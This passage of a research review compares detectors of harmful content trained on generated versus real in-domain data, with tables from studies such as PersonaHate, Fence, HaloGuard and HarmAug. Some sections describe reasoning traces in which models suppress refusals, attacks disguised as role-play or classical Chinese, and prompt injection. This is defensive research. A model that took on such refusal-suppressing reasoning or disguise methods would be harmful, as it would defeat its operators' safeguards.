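Training on ordinary and adversarial statements together gives the best result in seven of the eight rows and a tie in the other. The detector may learn different things from each kind, but the combined set is also about twice as large as either part. Hartvigsen and colleagues had far more ordinary statements than they used, so they could have controlled for size by training a detector on twice as many. Without that comparison, the table does not show that adding adversarial statements helps more than adding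 the same number of ordinary ones.

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) tested a stronger form of adversarial generation on chatbot replies. The study used reinforcement learning to train the language model LLaMA-13B to write implicitly toxic replies. The reward combined a learned preference for implicit toxicity with a penalty for replies that an existing detector classified as toxic. With the penalty alone, 20.9% of replies were toxic, compared with 58.8% with the full reward. The weak result from the penalty alone resembles the failure of evasion-only training in CITA.

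The existing detector was a RoBERTa model trained on BAD, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into toxic replies. Wen and colleagues trained another RoBERTa model on BAD plus 4,000 human-labeled generated replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from the trained LLaMA. The table gives recall on toxic replies, in percent.

| Training data | BAD | GPT-3.5 replies | Trained LLaMA replies |
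|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | 75.15 | 35.91 | 9.84 |
| BAD and GPT-3.5 replies | 76.31 | 80.11 | 71.58 |
| BAD, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA replies | 78.16 | 82.32 | 78.69 |

Adding the GPT-3.5 replies, which needed no reinforcement learning, to the training data raises recall on the LLaMA replies from 9.84% to 71.58%. Adding the LLaMA replies as well raises it by another 7.1 points. The percentages imply that this test set contains 183 toxic replies, so the further gain amounts to 13 replies. The sampling error on that gain is about 9 points if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to miss the same replies. The detector trained on both sets also had twice as many generated replies to learn from. GPT-3.5 was instructed to be subtle, so its replies are hardly ordinary text, but training a generator against a detector may have added little beyond what they provided.

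Wen and colleagues conclude that the new data do not harm performance on BAD, but they measured only recall, which also rises if a detector flags more text of every kind, harmless or toxic. They describe the 4,000 added replies as toxic, and if the set contained no harmless ones, training on it would encourage the detector to flag more harmless text too.

### Learning from the text or from the judges

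Distillation could also explain *PersonaHate*'s results. This is a well-known way to transfer larger models' abilities to a small model by training it on their answers. *PersonaHate*'s labels come from a vote of six models, so a detector could improve by learning to imitate them, even if the generated texts were not especially useful.

The scores are consistent with the detectors imitating the judges. The researchers tested four of the six judges on the same benchmarks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 80.8%, GPT-4o-mini 79.7%, Llama Guard 3 74.3% and OpenAI Moderation 73.6%. The best fine-tuned detector, Cardiff-RoBERTa, averaged 79.0%. Excluding Cardiff-RoBERTa's result on Davidson, which was in its training data, no fine-tuned detector beats the best of these four judges by more than 0.8 points on any benchmark. Imitation would also fit Llama-3.1-8B's even gains, since the model could apply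 the judges' standard for hate speech to texts from any source.

Imitation cannot be the whole explanation. In *PersonaHate*'s diversity experiment, the same judges labelled all the texts, but training sets of equal size gave different results, so the text affects how much a detector can learn from the labels. The objection does not apply to Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used human labels, or to ToxiGen, whose labels came from the prompts.

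Researchers could separate the two effects by taking real, unlabelled posts, having the same six judges label them, and training the same detectors on a balanced set of 67,452. If the generated texts still gave better results, the difference would have to come from the texts themselves, perhaps from their even coverage of 34 groups. *PersonaHate* already used 3.5 years of 4chan posts to infer its personas, so it could have included a version of this test. Posts from several platforms would make the test fairer, since 4chan has its own slang and subjects.

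Finding enough hateful posts could be the main difficulty. Antypas and Camacho-Collados mention a common assumption that only about 1% of social-media content is hateful. At that rate, the judges would have to read about 3.4 million random posts to find 33,726 hateful examples, the number in the training set. They labelled 791,283 generated texts and found 109,788 hateful ones. Even if real posts were equally good training data, obtaining hateful examples by generation could still require less labelling.

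## Where in-domain training stays ahead, and why

Generated text can replace human-written text from another platform with little loss, but it is a weaker substitute for data from the target domain. The detector trained on CITA's samples did worse than the in-domain detectors on COLD and CNTP, and Cardiff-RoBERTa got worse on Davidson after fine-tuning on generated text. Only some of the causes of such losses are easy to fix.

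### Real and synthetic data compared directly

*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) compares BERT cyberbullying detectors trained on three kinds of data. Accuracy was 81.5% with real messages labelled by humans, 79.1% with real messages labelled by Llama, and 75.8% with data written by Llama. Synthetic labels therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and synthetic text lowered it by a further 3.3 points if Llama's labels were about equally reliable on both kinds of text.

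Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, used four English datasets: OLID, SocialBiasFrames, Founta (about 100,000 tweets) and Agreement. Agreement has over 10,000 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, and its creators designed it to study disagreement among annotators. Casula and Tonelli trained RoBERTa on 500 or 2,000 posts from one dataset and tested it on all four. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on the same posts and added 2,000 of its texts to the training data. As a simpler alternative, they repeated real posts until the training set was equally large.

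The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over ten runs. For each test set, the last column shows the best result from four ways of prompting GPT-2, which slightly overstates how well the generated data performs.

| Test set | 2,000 posts, same dataset | 2,000 posts, best other dataset | 500 posts, same dataset | 500 posts plus repeats | 500 posts plus generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
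| Agreement | 77.0 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Founta | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| SocialBiasFrames | 81.3 | 63.3 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| OLID | 89.7 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 86.5 | 85.5 |

In-domain training leads by 13.5 points on Agreement and 18.0 on SocialBiasFrames, but by only 1.0 on Founta, and it is slightly behind on OLID. Founta and OLID are easy datasets with few ambiguous tweets, so even a detector trained on other data classifies most of their tweets correctly.

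On three of the four test sets, adding 1,500 real posts to the original 500 improved scores by 4.2 to 5.4 points more than adding 2,000 generated texts did. Repeating the original 500 posts also worked better than adding generated texts on those three. RoBERTa was probably undertrained on the 500 posts alone. With 100 posts set aside for validation, Casula and Tonelli's settings imply about 39 weight updates on the original posts and 225 on the enlarged sets, so much of the apparent benefit of generated texts may come from longer training.

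This is weak evidence against current methods because GPT-2 is far less capable than newer generators, and Casula and Tonelli kept only generated texts whose intended label matched the prediction of the detector trained on the original posts. This filter removes any texts that fooled the detector.

### A labelling policy the generator never saw

Without a platform's rules or examples, a generator's output reflects whatever its training data associated with words like "offensive". Even examples may not be enough to correct this. In SocialBiasFrames, one common swearword ranks 10,203rd by how informative it is about the offensive label. After Casula and Tonelli added texts from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 2,000 of the dataset's posts, the word ranked fourth. Some words for identity groups also became more strongly associated with offence. A detector trained on the enlarged set would learn to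 rely on words that are much less informative about the original labels.

*ToxiLab* describes a more successful attempt to teach a generator local standards. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Mistral on a mixture of in-house datasets and used the output to train a small detector. On sexual content, the detector's F1 rose from 53.4% with the original Mistral to 83.5% with the fine-tuned one. On hate speech it rose only from 60.8% to 67.2%, and fine-tuning Mistral on the hate-speech dataset alone lowered it to 59.0% or less. Learning the labelling policy does not explain the whole improvement, because the local examples also taught Mistral about topics and style and may have made it refuse less often. Still, the contrast suggests that examples convey a standard for explicit sexual content more easily than one for hate speech.

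Prompting a model with a written policy may work better than training one on labelled examples. In Kazemi and colleagues' cyberbullying test, GPT-4o reached 83.1% accuracy when prompted with the annotators' guidelines, compared with 81.5% for BERT trained on real messages and human labels. The guidelines evidently contained much of what a model could learn from the labelled examples, at least for a model large enough to apply them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a similar success in detecting media bias. Three language models voted on 48,330 labels, and detectors trained on those labels matched detectors trained on human ones. In-domain training can therefore keep its advantage without human labelling if a model can apply the operator's standard reliably.

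A mismatch in labeling policy produces errors in one direction on one kind of text, such as false alarms on swearing that attacks nobody. Changing the threshold only trades these for other errors. To confirm the cause, a team can have its own annotators relabel a sample of the generated texts, then train one detector on the old labels and another on the new ones. Because the texts are the same, any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from the labels.

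### Local topics, slang and context

New slang, local politicians and running jokes appear in a platform's posts before they appear in a generator's training data. Conversations are a particular problem because harm in them can depend on who is speaking and what has already happened. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared bullying conversations written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama-3.3-70B with conversations among teenagers. The models reproduced the general pattern of bullies having more power than victims, but they got the amount and timing of harm wrong. They also distributed aggressive behaviour differently among bullies, victims and supporters.

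The errors depended on the generator. GPT-4o wrote too little harmful content and Grok-2 too much, while Llama came closest to the real conversations but made the roles too similar. A detector trained on one model's conversations could therefore learn to expect more or less hostility than the platform has, even if every label is defensible.

These comparisons may overstate or understate how much synthetic chats differ from ordinary ones, because the teenagers were also playing assigned roles in four invented scenarios. Expert annotators labelled the teenagers' conversations, while GPT-4o labelled the synthetic ones, so some differences in the kinds of bullying may come from the labelling.

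A post's original wording seems to matter less than its content. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, had a language model rewrite the posts in existing English datasets so that researchers could share the data without exposing the originals. Detectors trained on the rewritten posts did about as well as those trained on the originals, sometimes better, and seemed more robust on other datasets. A rewritten post presumably keeps most of the original's subject and meaning, unlike text generated from a general instruction. Rewriting preserves the in-domain advantage but still requires real in-domain posts.

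A gap in local knowledge should be largest on posts whose names, slang or subjects are rare in the generated data. A team can sort its test posts by how many of their words are missing from that data and compare the detectors at each level. It should also compare them separately for each identity group that the posts attack. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, found that the effect of synthetic data varied greatly between identity groups and that simpler methods of adding data sometimes worked better than language models.

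Missing context needs a different check. If people can reproduce a post's label only when they see the whole conversation, the detector needs that conversation as input, and training on more single posts from any source will help little.

### The platform's proportion of harmful text

Most generated training sets are balanced or nearly so, while harmful posts are a small minority on most platforms. A detector trained on balanced data gives probabilities that are correct for a balanced stream of text. If s is its probability that a text is harmful and π is the share of harmful posts on the platform, the corrected probability is

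p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

When 10% of posts are harmful, a post that scores 0.8 has only a 31% probability of being harmful. A post is more likely to be harmful than harmless only if it scores above 0.9. This calculation assumes that the scores were accurate on the training data and that harmful and harmless posts each resemble those in the training data. In-domain data avoids the need for this correction only if the team keeps the natural proportions when it builds the training set.

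*HALOGUARD 1.0* reports that adding translations without a limit unintentionally raised harmless translated requests to 65.6% of the training pool, which made the detector catch fewer harmful requests in English. In the released version, harmless translations make up 44.7% of the pool. The detector also has a separate threshold for each category, set on held-out data, to allow more false alarms for high-risk subjects than for subjects with many legitimate uses.

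Class proportions cannot explain every in-domain lead, however. Casula and Tonelli used equal numbers of offensive and harmless posts in every training set, and the gaps on Agreement and SocialBiasFrames were still large. AUC does not depend on class proportions, so the rise from 0.672 to 0.891 in Shubeli and colleagues' experiment must have come from better ranking of the texts.

If two detectors have similar AUCs on the platform's posts but different F1 scores, the team can choose a new threshold for each on a random sample of labelled posts, then compare them on a second random sample. If the gap disappears, the cause was calibration, and the team doesn't need a new training set. Both samples must be large, because 1,000 posts from a platform with 1% harmful content would contain only about ten harmful ones.

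### Fine-grained categories

Many operators need to know what kind of harm a text contains, because a threat may require a different response from an insult. A generator can cover such categories only if someone describes them, and even then it may mix them up or produce them in the wrong proportions. Kazemi and colleagues saw such distortions in their 2026 study, whose categories included threats, defamation, exclusion and several kinds of insult.

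*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests much finer distinctions in reasoning traces, the text that some language models write while working towards an answer. Its dataset contains 1,018 traces in which four open models moved towards complying with a harmful request. Each of the 56,931 sentences is labelled with one of sixteen roles, such as suppressing a refusal, breaking a harmful task into steps or acknowledging a risk. The table compares the best off-the-shelf model, prompted with definitions and a few examples, with four models fine-tuned on the dataset's labels. Macro F1 weights all categories equally, including the rarest, which accounts for only 0.5% of the sentences.

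| Model | Fine-tuned on HarmThoughts | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 0.5621 | 0.6964 |
| BERT | yes | 0.4769 | 0.6098 |
| RoBERTa | yes | 0.4991 | 0.6299 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | yes | 0.6175 | 0.7590 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 0.6437 | 0.7719 |

The two Llama models beat Gemini by 5.5 and 8.2 points of macro F1, even though they are small enough to run on every sentence with little compute. BERT and RoBERTa did not beat Gemini, so in-domain labels don't guarantee success if the network is too weak for the task. The comparison is also between fine-tuning and prompting, and no model in it was trained on generated adversarial data.

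Two details make the size of the lead uncertain. Kakkar and colleagues describe a common test set, but their table gives 54,208 scored sentences for Gemini, nearly the whole dataset, while the fine-tuned models can only have been tested on the sentences held out of their training. People also labelled just 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset using those as examples, so the Llama models may have gained some of their advantage by learning Claude's labelling patterns. That advantage would still be useful to an operator satisfied with Claude's labels, which cost only $22.38 in total.

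All the models in the table lack context that the labels depend on. A sentence warning that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if harmful instructions follow. Claude saw the whole trace when it assigned the labels, while the models classified each sentence separately. Some of their errors are therefore unavoidable, however good the training data.

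Kakkar and colleagues also merged the sixteen labels into broader groups. Methods that use a model's internal activations scored about 0.70 to 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones, but 0.25 to 0.50 with all sixteen labels. Part of that drop is inevitable, because confusing two kinds of harm counts as an error only when they have separate labels. The test did not include the fine-tuned Llama models, so it does not show whether their lead over Gemini grows as the categories become finer.

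A team can check this on its own data by scoring both detectors on the detailed categories and then on harmful versus harmless. If the in-domain detector leads only on the detailed categories, generated data may be good enough for an initial filter, and the team can reserve its labelled posts for a second model that sorts the flagged texts into categories. Each detector's confusion matrix will indicate which categories need more labelled examples.

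### Judgements on which annotators disagree

Some labels depend on who is judging. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, studied five datasets of subjective ratings, including ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as Cohen's kappa), was between 0.24 and 0.44. Age was the strongest demographic predictor of ratings in the toxicity and offensiveness datasets, so a platform with mostly teenage users and one with mostly older users could label the same content differently under the same written rules.

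Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text. To fill gaps in the data, they also had a language model rate texts in the role of people with different backgrounds. These synthetic ratings matched human ones moderately well, but the best way to combine them with real ratings depended on the dataset. The experiment added synthetic ratings to real texts, so it did not test the quality of generated posts. Its results suggest that a team cannot assume a way of combining ratings that works on one dataset will represent another community's judgements.

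The demographic information was more useful on some datasets than on others. On toxicity, where many groups took part and agreement was low, Xu and colleagues' model outperformed every competitor for every demographic group. On the safety dataset, where background had little influence on the ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Low agreement alone therefore does not show that groups have different standards, since individual taste or unclear instructions can also produce it.

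Contested judgements could explain Casula and Tonelli's results. RoBERTa scored 90.0 on Founta after training on 2,000 Agreement tweets, almost as high as the in-domain detector, but only 63.5 on Agreement after training on Founta. The model seems to learn ordinary offensiveness well enough from the Agreement tweets, and little about disputed cases from Founta. However, Agreement covers only three political topics, so unfamiliar subject matter could also explain the difference.

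A team can separate these causes by keeping the individual votes and comparing the detectors on unanimous and split decisions within each topic. If the in-domain detector leads mainly on split decisions, that suggests local judgement is the cause. The team can then ask a new panel from the same community to label those texts. If the detector keeps its lead under the new labels, it has learned a standard that the community shares; otherwise, it has probably learned the first annotators' preferences.

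That second possibility is realistic. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, no text appeared in both the training and test sets, but many annotators did (the overlap was 92% for offensiveness and 40% for toxicity). The model is meant to predict these annotators' ratings, so learning their habits helps, but that knowledge is of no use to an operator who has hired new annotators.

### Skill at a dataset's errors

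Part of any in-domain lead may thus come from learning a dataset's quirks or mistakes. Where a label is wrong, a detector trained on generated data would lose points for a correct answer. *HALOGUARD 1.0* makes a version of this argument about its own detector, which was trained on data generated from a written constitution and tested on public benchmarks. The paper reviews 1,420 of the detector's apparent failures in English and classifies 731 as errors in the benchmark labels, 648 as real errors and 41 as too ambiguous to decide.

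The developers attributed 77% of the detector's apparent misses of harmful requests to errors in the benchmark, but only 3% of its false alarms. Together with the totals, these percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 false alarms. After correction, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%.

Some of the labels do look wrong. The benchmarks counted requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination as harmful, and few operators would want to block either. But the developers judged the labels against their own constitution, so a "mislabel" can reflect a benchmark policy that is stricter than theirs. Since that constitution does not cover plain insults, a forum that used the detector on its users' posts would count every insult the detector let through as a miss.

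The review also covered only failures, which biases the corrected scores upwards. The developers describe these scores as a conservative lower bound because they did not review every failure. However, if annotators labelled too many requests harmful, some of the requests that the detector "correctly" flagged must also be harmless under the constitution. The smaller model flags about 905 of every 1,000 requests labelled harmful in the benchmarks. If 5% of those 905 were mislabelled, the model would have about 45 more false alarms that the review could not find. For a fair correction, reviewers would need to check a random sample of all the test texts without knowing how the detector had classified them.

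The in-domain advantage would still be real after a fair review. HaloGuard's developers can reasonably judge their detector by their constitution because it states what they want the detector to do. An operator with a different policy can likewise judge its detector by its own labels, because the detector has to follow that policy even where other platforms would decide differently. Matching a policy is a mere quirk only when nobody intends to enforce it, as with many public benchmarks.

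Mistakes in applying the policy are different, because an operator has no use for a detector that has learned a tired annotator's slips or, as may have happened with COLD, an automatic labeller's errors. The operator can measure how much of the in-domain detector's lead comes from learning these mistakes by having trained moderators relabel a random sample of test posts under the current rules, without seeing the old labels. Any lead that remains on the new labels is useful on the platform, and the rest came from learning the old mistakes.

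## Combining generated and in-domain data

A team that adds generated data to its own labelled posts has to decide how much weight to give each source. A few hundred in-domain examples follow the right labelling policy, but so small a sample may happen to contain few threats, or many posts about one event, which makes what a detector learns from it noisy. Thousands of generated texts are easy to produce and make this noise small, but they do not remove any consistent difference between generated texts and the platform's own posts or rules.

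### Noise and bias

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived an upper limit on the resulting error in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Suppose a team trains a detector to minimise a weighted error, with weight α on n in-domain examples and weight 1 − α on N generated ones. With high probability, the detector's error rate on in-domain posts is at most

best achievable error + C · √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/N) + 2(1 − α)(D + λ)

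The middle term is the noise. C is larger for more flexible detectors and depends only weakly on the number of examples. The last term is the bias, which has two parts:

- D measures how different the texts are. Any two detectors of the chosen type disagree on some share of the generated texts and some share of the in-domain texts. D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of detectors.
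- λ is the lowest total error that a single detector can have on the two sources. It is high when their labelling policies conflict, because no detector can then satisfy both.

A team can estimate D from unlabelled text (the full theorem adds a term for the error in that estimate), but estimating λ requires labels from both sources. Generating more text reduces only the noise. The bound is too loose to predict a neural network's accuracy, since for a model of BERT's size it allows an error rate above 100%.

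A simpler problem gives usable numbers. Suppose someone wants to estimate an average from n in-domain measurements and 10,000 generated ones, all with a variance of 1, and the generated ones are too high by b = 0.1 on average. If the in-domain average gets weight w and the generated average gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

w²/n + (1 − w)²(1/10,000 + b²)

and the best weight is

w = (1/10,000 + b²) / (1/n + 1/10,000 + b²)

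The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for three ways of using the data.

| In-domain items | Best weight on them | Error, in-domain only | Error, every item counted equally | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

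The 10,000 generated items are about as useful as 99 in-domain items, and an unlimited number would be only as useful as 100. With 100 in-domain items, weighting the two sets correctly reduces the error by 29% compared with using the in-domain items alone, while pooling the two sets without weights barely reduces it. With 10,000 in-domain items, pooling makes the error five times as large as it would be without the generated items.

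The example illustrates the trade-off but does not predict a detector's accuracy. A detector learns many features, each with its own bias, and nobody knows the size of those biases in advance. Generated texts can also cover kinds of abuse that the in-domain sample lacks, and the averaging problem has no equivalent of this.

### Little or no labelled in-domain data

A team with no labelled harmful posts usually still has plenty of harmless ones, because most of its traffic is harmless. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) took harmless training queries from real logs and generated the harmful ones for two applications at the bank JPMorgan Chase. They used 500 queries of each kind for blocking prompt injection (attempts to override an application's instructions) in a search engine for financial reports, and 250 of each for blocking off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot.

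One language model wrote the harmful queries. A second compared each one with a real query, guessed which was artificial and explained why. A third used the explanations to improve the first model's instructions. Unlike the detector in two-player training, the second model stayed fixed and tried to identify artificial queries rather than harmful ones.

All the test queries were real and labelled by people. The table gives macro F1.

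| Detector | Prompt injection | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, no fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-1B, data generated in one pass | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-1B, data from the full method | 0.92 | 0.66 |

A detector that labelled every query safe would get the scores in the first row, so training on generated attacks turned a useless detector of prompt injection into a good one. The off-topic result is much weaker than the improvement suggests. That result and the 76% accuracy imply that the detector caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others.

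As with Kang and colleagues' detector, the high score on real prompt injections rules out heavy reliance on a source shortcut. But Lakara and colleagues did encounter the problem when they also let the second model's instructions evolve. The model drifted from detecting artificial text to detecting harmful text, because the two always occurred together in its examples.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generated both classes from a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. Their method lists the ways cases under the policy can vary and generates borderline cases for each. One model then defends the intended label before two others acting as judges. If the judges do not both accept the label within two rounds, the generator revises the text or eventually discards it. Mazza and Levi made 1,000 training texts for each of four policies, covering repeated customer messages, employees'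 locations, the format of an AI agent's plans, and health advice.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on these texts raised its average accuracy on the human-curated test sets from 64% to 91%. GPT-5-mini, which generated and judged the training texts, averaged 87%. Most of the fine-tuned model's lead came from health advice, where it scored 89% and GPT-5-mini scored 73%. On the other three policies, the two models were within two points of each other.

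Label checking was crucial. In a separate comparison, accuracy on human data was 85% with the debate, 58% without any check, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own output. A generator is most likely to mislabel borderline cases, so leaving them unchecked may cancel the benefit of generating them.

Mazza and Levi also built synthetic test sets, which people checked. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano scored 5 to 11 points higher on these than on the human-curated sets for three of the four policies. Familiarity with generated text may explain some of the difference, but GPT-4.1, which had no such fine-tuning, also scored much higher on the synthetic tests for privacy and health advice, so those tests must be easier. A team that tests only on generated text is therefore likely to overestimate its detector, whatever data it used for training.

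When a new subject of hate emerges, even an established platform has no labelled examples of it. *PersonaHate* tested this case on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark covering hostility towards Asian and older people and posts about masks, vaccines, the Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine. It generated 540 texts on these subjects, labelled them by its usual vote of six models, and fine-tuned three detectors.

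| Model | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 76.7 |

An average of 90 texts per subject was enough to raise Llama-3.1-8B's score by 15.7 points. Imitation of the judges is a less convincing explanation for this gain than it is on the older benchmarks. Of two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8 overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 3% of the hateful posts about masks and 1% of those about the Capitol riot.

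Those low figures may partly reflect labelling policy. The judges' definition of hate speech covers attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion and disability, and an angry post about people in masks may not meet it. If the benchmark uses a broader definition, a detector could improve its F1 score simply by flagging more posts, and F1 alone cannot show whether that happened. Fine-tuning the same models on 540 generated texts about older subjects would show how much of the gain came from the new subjects.

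*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that makes such updates routinely. The security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update a commercial guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each update begins when staff confirm that the current version misses a new kind of harmful content or a new way of disguising it. They supply a description and at least 30 examples. Several language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless texts, and automated checks remove or repair bad ones. The detector labels each remaining text eight times. The system keeps every text that the detector labels wrongly or with low confidence at least once, along with some of the easy ones. This leaves 50% to 70% of the batch for training.

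The test sets for new threats come from real traffic, plus a few harmless cases that staff added. They exclude the examples used for generation. The table gives F1 for six successive updates.

| New threat | Before its update | After its update | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
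| Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The final scores may be a little too high. The system releases a new version only if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and otherwise it continues training or generates new data. If it used the reported test sets for this decision, it had more than one chance to do well on them. But the final version also scored 92 to 97 on three sets that Ming and colleagues built from other researchers' published attacks.

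An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's earlier procedure, labelling new batches by hand, took 40 to 90 hours and gave an equal or lower F1. For a narrow threat that experts can describe precisely, generated data can evidently replace most new labelling. The system handled 14 of 15 threats in two months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the generators' weakness in such languages.

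### A few hundred labelled examples

A team that already has a few hundred labelled examples can ask how much another hundred would help. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on increasing numbers of either human-labelled or synthetic texts in 11 languages. Llama-3 70B generated the synthetic texts using ten real examples. The tasks were sentiment, topic and intent classification, so the results apply to harmful content only by analogy.

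For XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, synthetic and human-labelled data were about equally useful up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, results kept improving with human-labelled data but levelled off with synthetic data. With 400 examples, human-labelled data was ahead by up to 5 percentage points in English and German and by up to 10 in the other nine languages. Training on synthetic data was also less reliable, with more runs ending below random guessing.

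The early plateau fits the averaging example, where bias limits the value of even an unlimited supply of data. Pecher and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of variety in the generated texts, and they took no steps to increase variety during generation. *PersonaHate* reports gains from using several generators, which suggests that better generation could postpone the plateau. Pecher and colleagues also tested generated and real texts separately, so adding generated texts might still help a team that has 400 real ones.

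Casula and Tonelli combined generated and real posts, using the older generator GPT-2. On three of four datasets, adding real posts helped more than adding generated ones. At this stage a team should probably spend its next hours labelling real posts, unless a category is so rare that labelling more would turn up hardly any examples of it.

### Large labelled datasets

OpenAI faced this problem of rare categories when it built its moderation model. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The models are now old, but the experiment is still unusually informative because the researchers added three kinds of data in turn and tested each version on real traffic. The first training set had about 90,000 public texts, the second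 added 69,000 curated synthetic texts, and the third added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic.

The table gives AUPR averaged over three runs. The last row, calculated for this report, is the unweighted average over all eight of the model's categories.

| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
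| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Average of all eight | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.713 |

Adding synthetic texts raised the average by 0.07, and adding a slightly smaller number of in-domain texts raised it by another 0.26. But Markov and colleagues added the synthetic texts first and did not train on public and in-domain data without them, so the synthetic texts may have contributed nothing once the in-domain texts were included.

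Another part of the experiment supports this possibility. Markov and colleagues also trained versions with 100,000 unlabelled texts from their traffic. They added a second output to the network to distinguish public text from traffic, and trained the rest of the network to make the two indistinguishable, so that the detector would rely on features common to both. This is an attempt to reduce D in the error bound. The method raised the average for public data alone from 0.385 to 0.532, and adding the synthetic texts then raised it only to 0.533. The unlabelled in-domain text had apparently already supplied most of what the synthetic texts could add.

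The quality of the synthetic texts also mattered. The curated ones included hard negatives, made by replacing the identity group in an insulting sentence with an object. By contrast, performance fell when Markov and colleagues added twice as many unchecked synthetic texts as they had real ones, with labels taken from the prompts. They suspect that noisy labels help when a team has almost no data but make a detector worse when it already has many good examples to learn from.

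Searching traffic selectively is an alternative to generating rare examples. Markov and colleagues used the current detector to choose texts for people to label, combining random texts with those that scored high or close to 0.5. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones. The share of hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%. Even at the higher rate, finding 1,000 hateful threats would mean labelling about 150,000 texts, so generation remains attractive for the rarest categories.

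*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) adds generated data to WildGuardMix, a large labelled dataset of requests to chatbots and replies. The researchers trained DeBERTa-large on WildGuardMix alone, as the baseline, and with 100,000 generated requests added. Each generated request was paired with a refusal, a harmful reply and an empty reply, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the resulting pairs. The table gives AUPR averaged over three runs.

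| Test set | WildGuardMix only | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 |

The generated data helped a lot on two other datasets but made little difference on the WildGuardMix test set, which matched the original training data. F1 there rose from 75.1% to 75.8%. This would be expected if the detector had already learned most of what it could about these test texts from the WildGuardMix training data. WildGuardMix itself contains synthetic examples, so the comparison is not purely between real and generated text. Imitation of Llama Guard 3 confounds the comparison less than in some other studies, because the baseline detector also learned from that model's outputs. Lee and colleagues found diminishing gains as they increased the generated set from 20,000 to 100,000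 requests.

Ilin and colleagues added up to a million generated queries to the original training data. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 49.2% with the original data to 58.9% with 100,000 generated queries, then fell to 55.4% with a million. On WildGuard's test set, it fell from 82.9% to 77.6% with the first 100,000, then rose to 85.5% with a million. These changes may partly reflect chance in training, but the results don't show that each further batch reliably helps.

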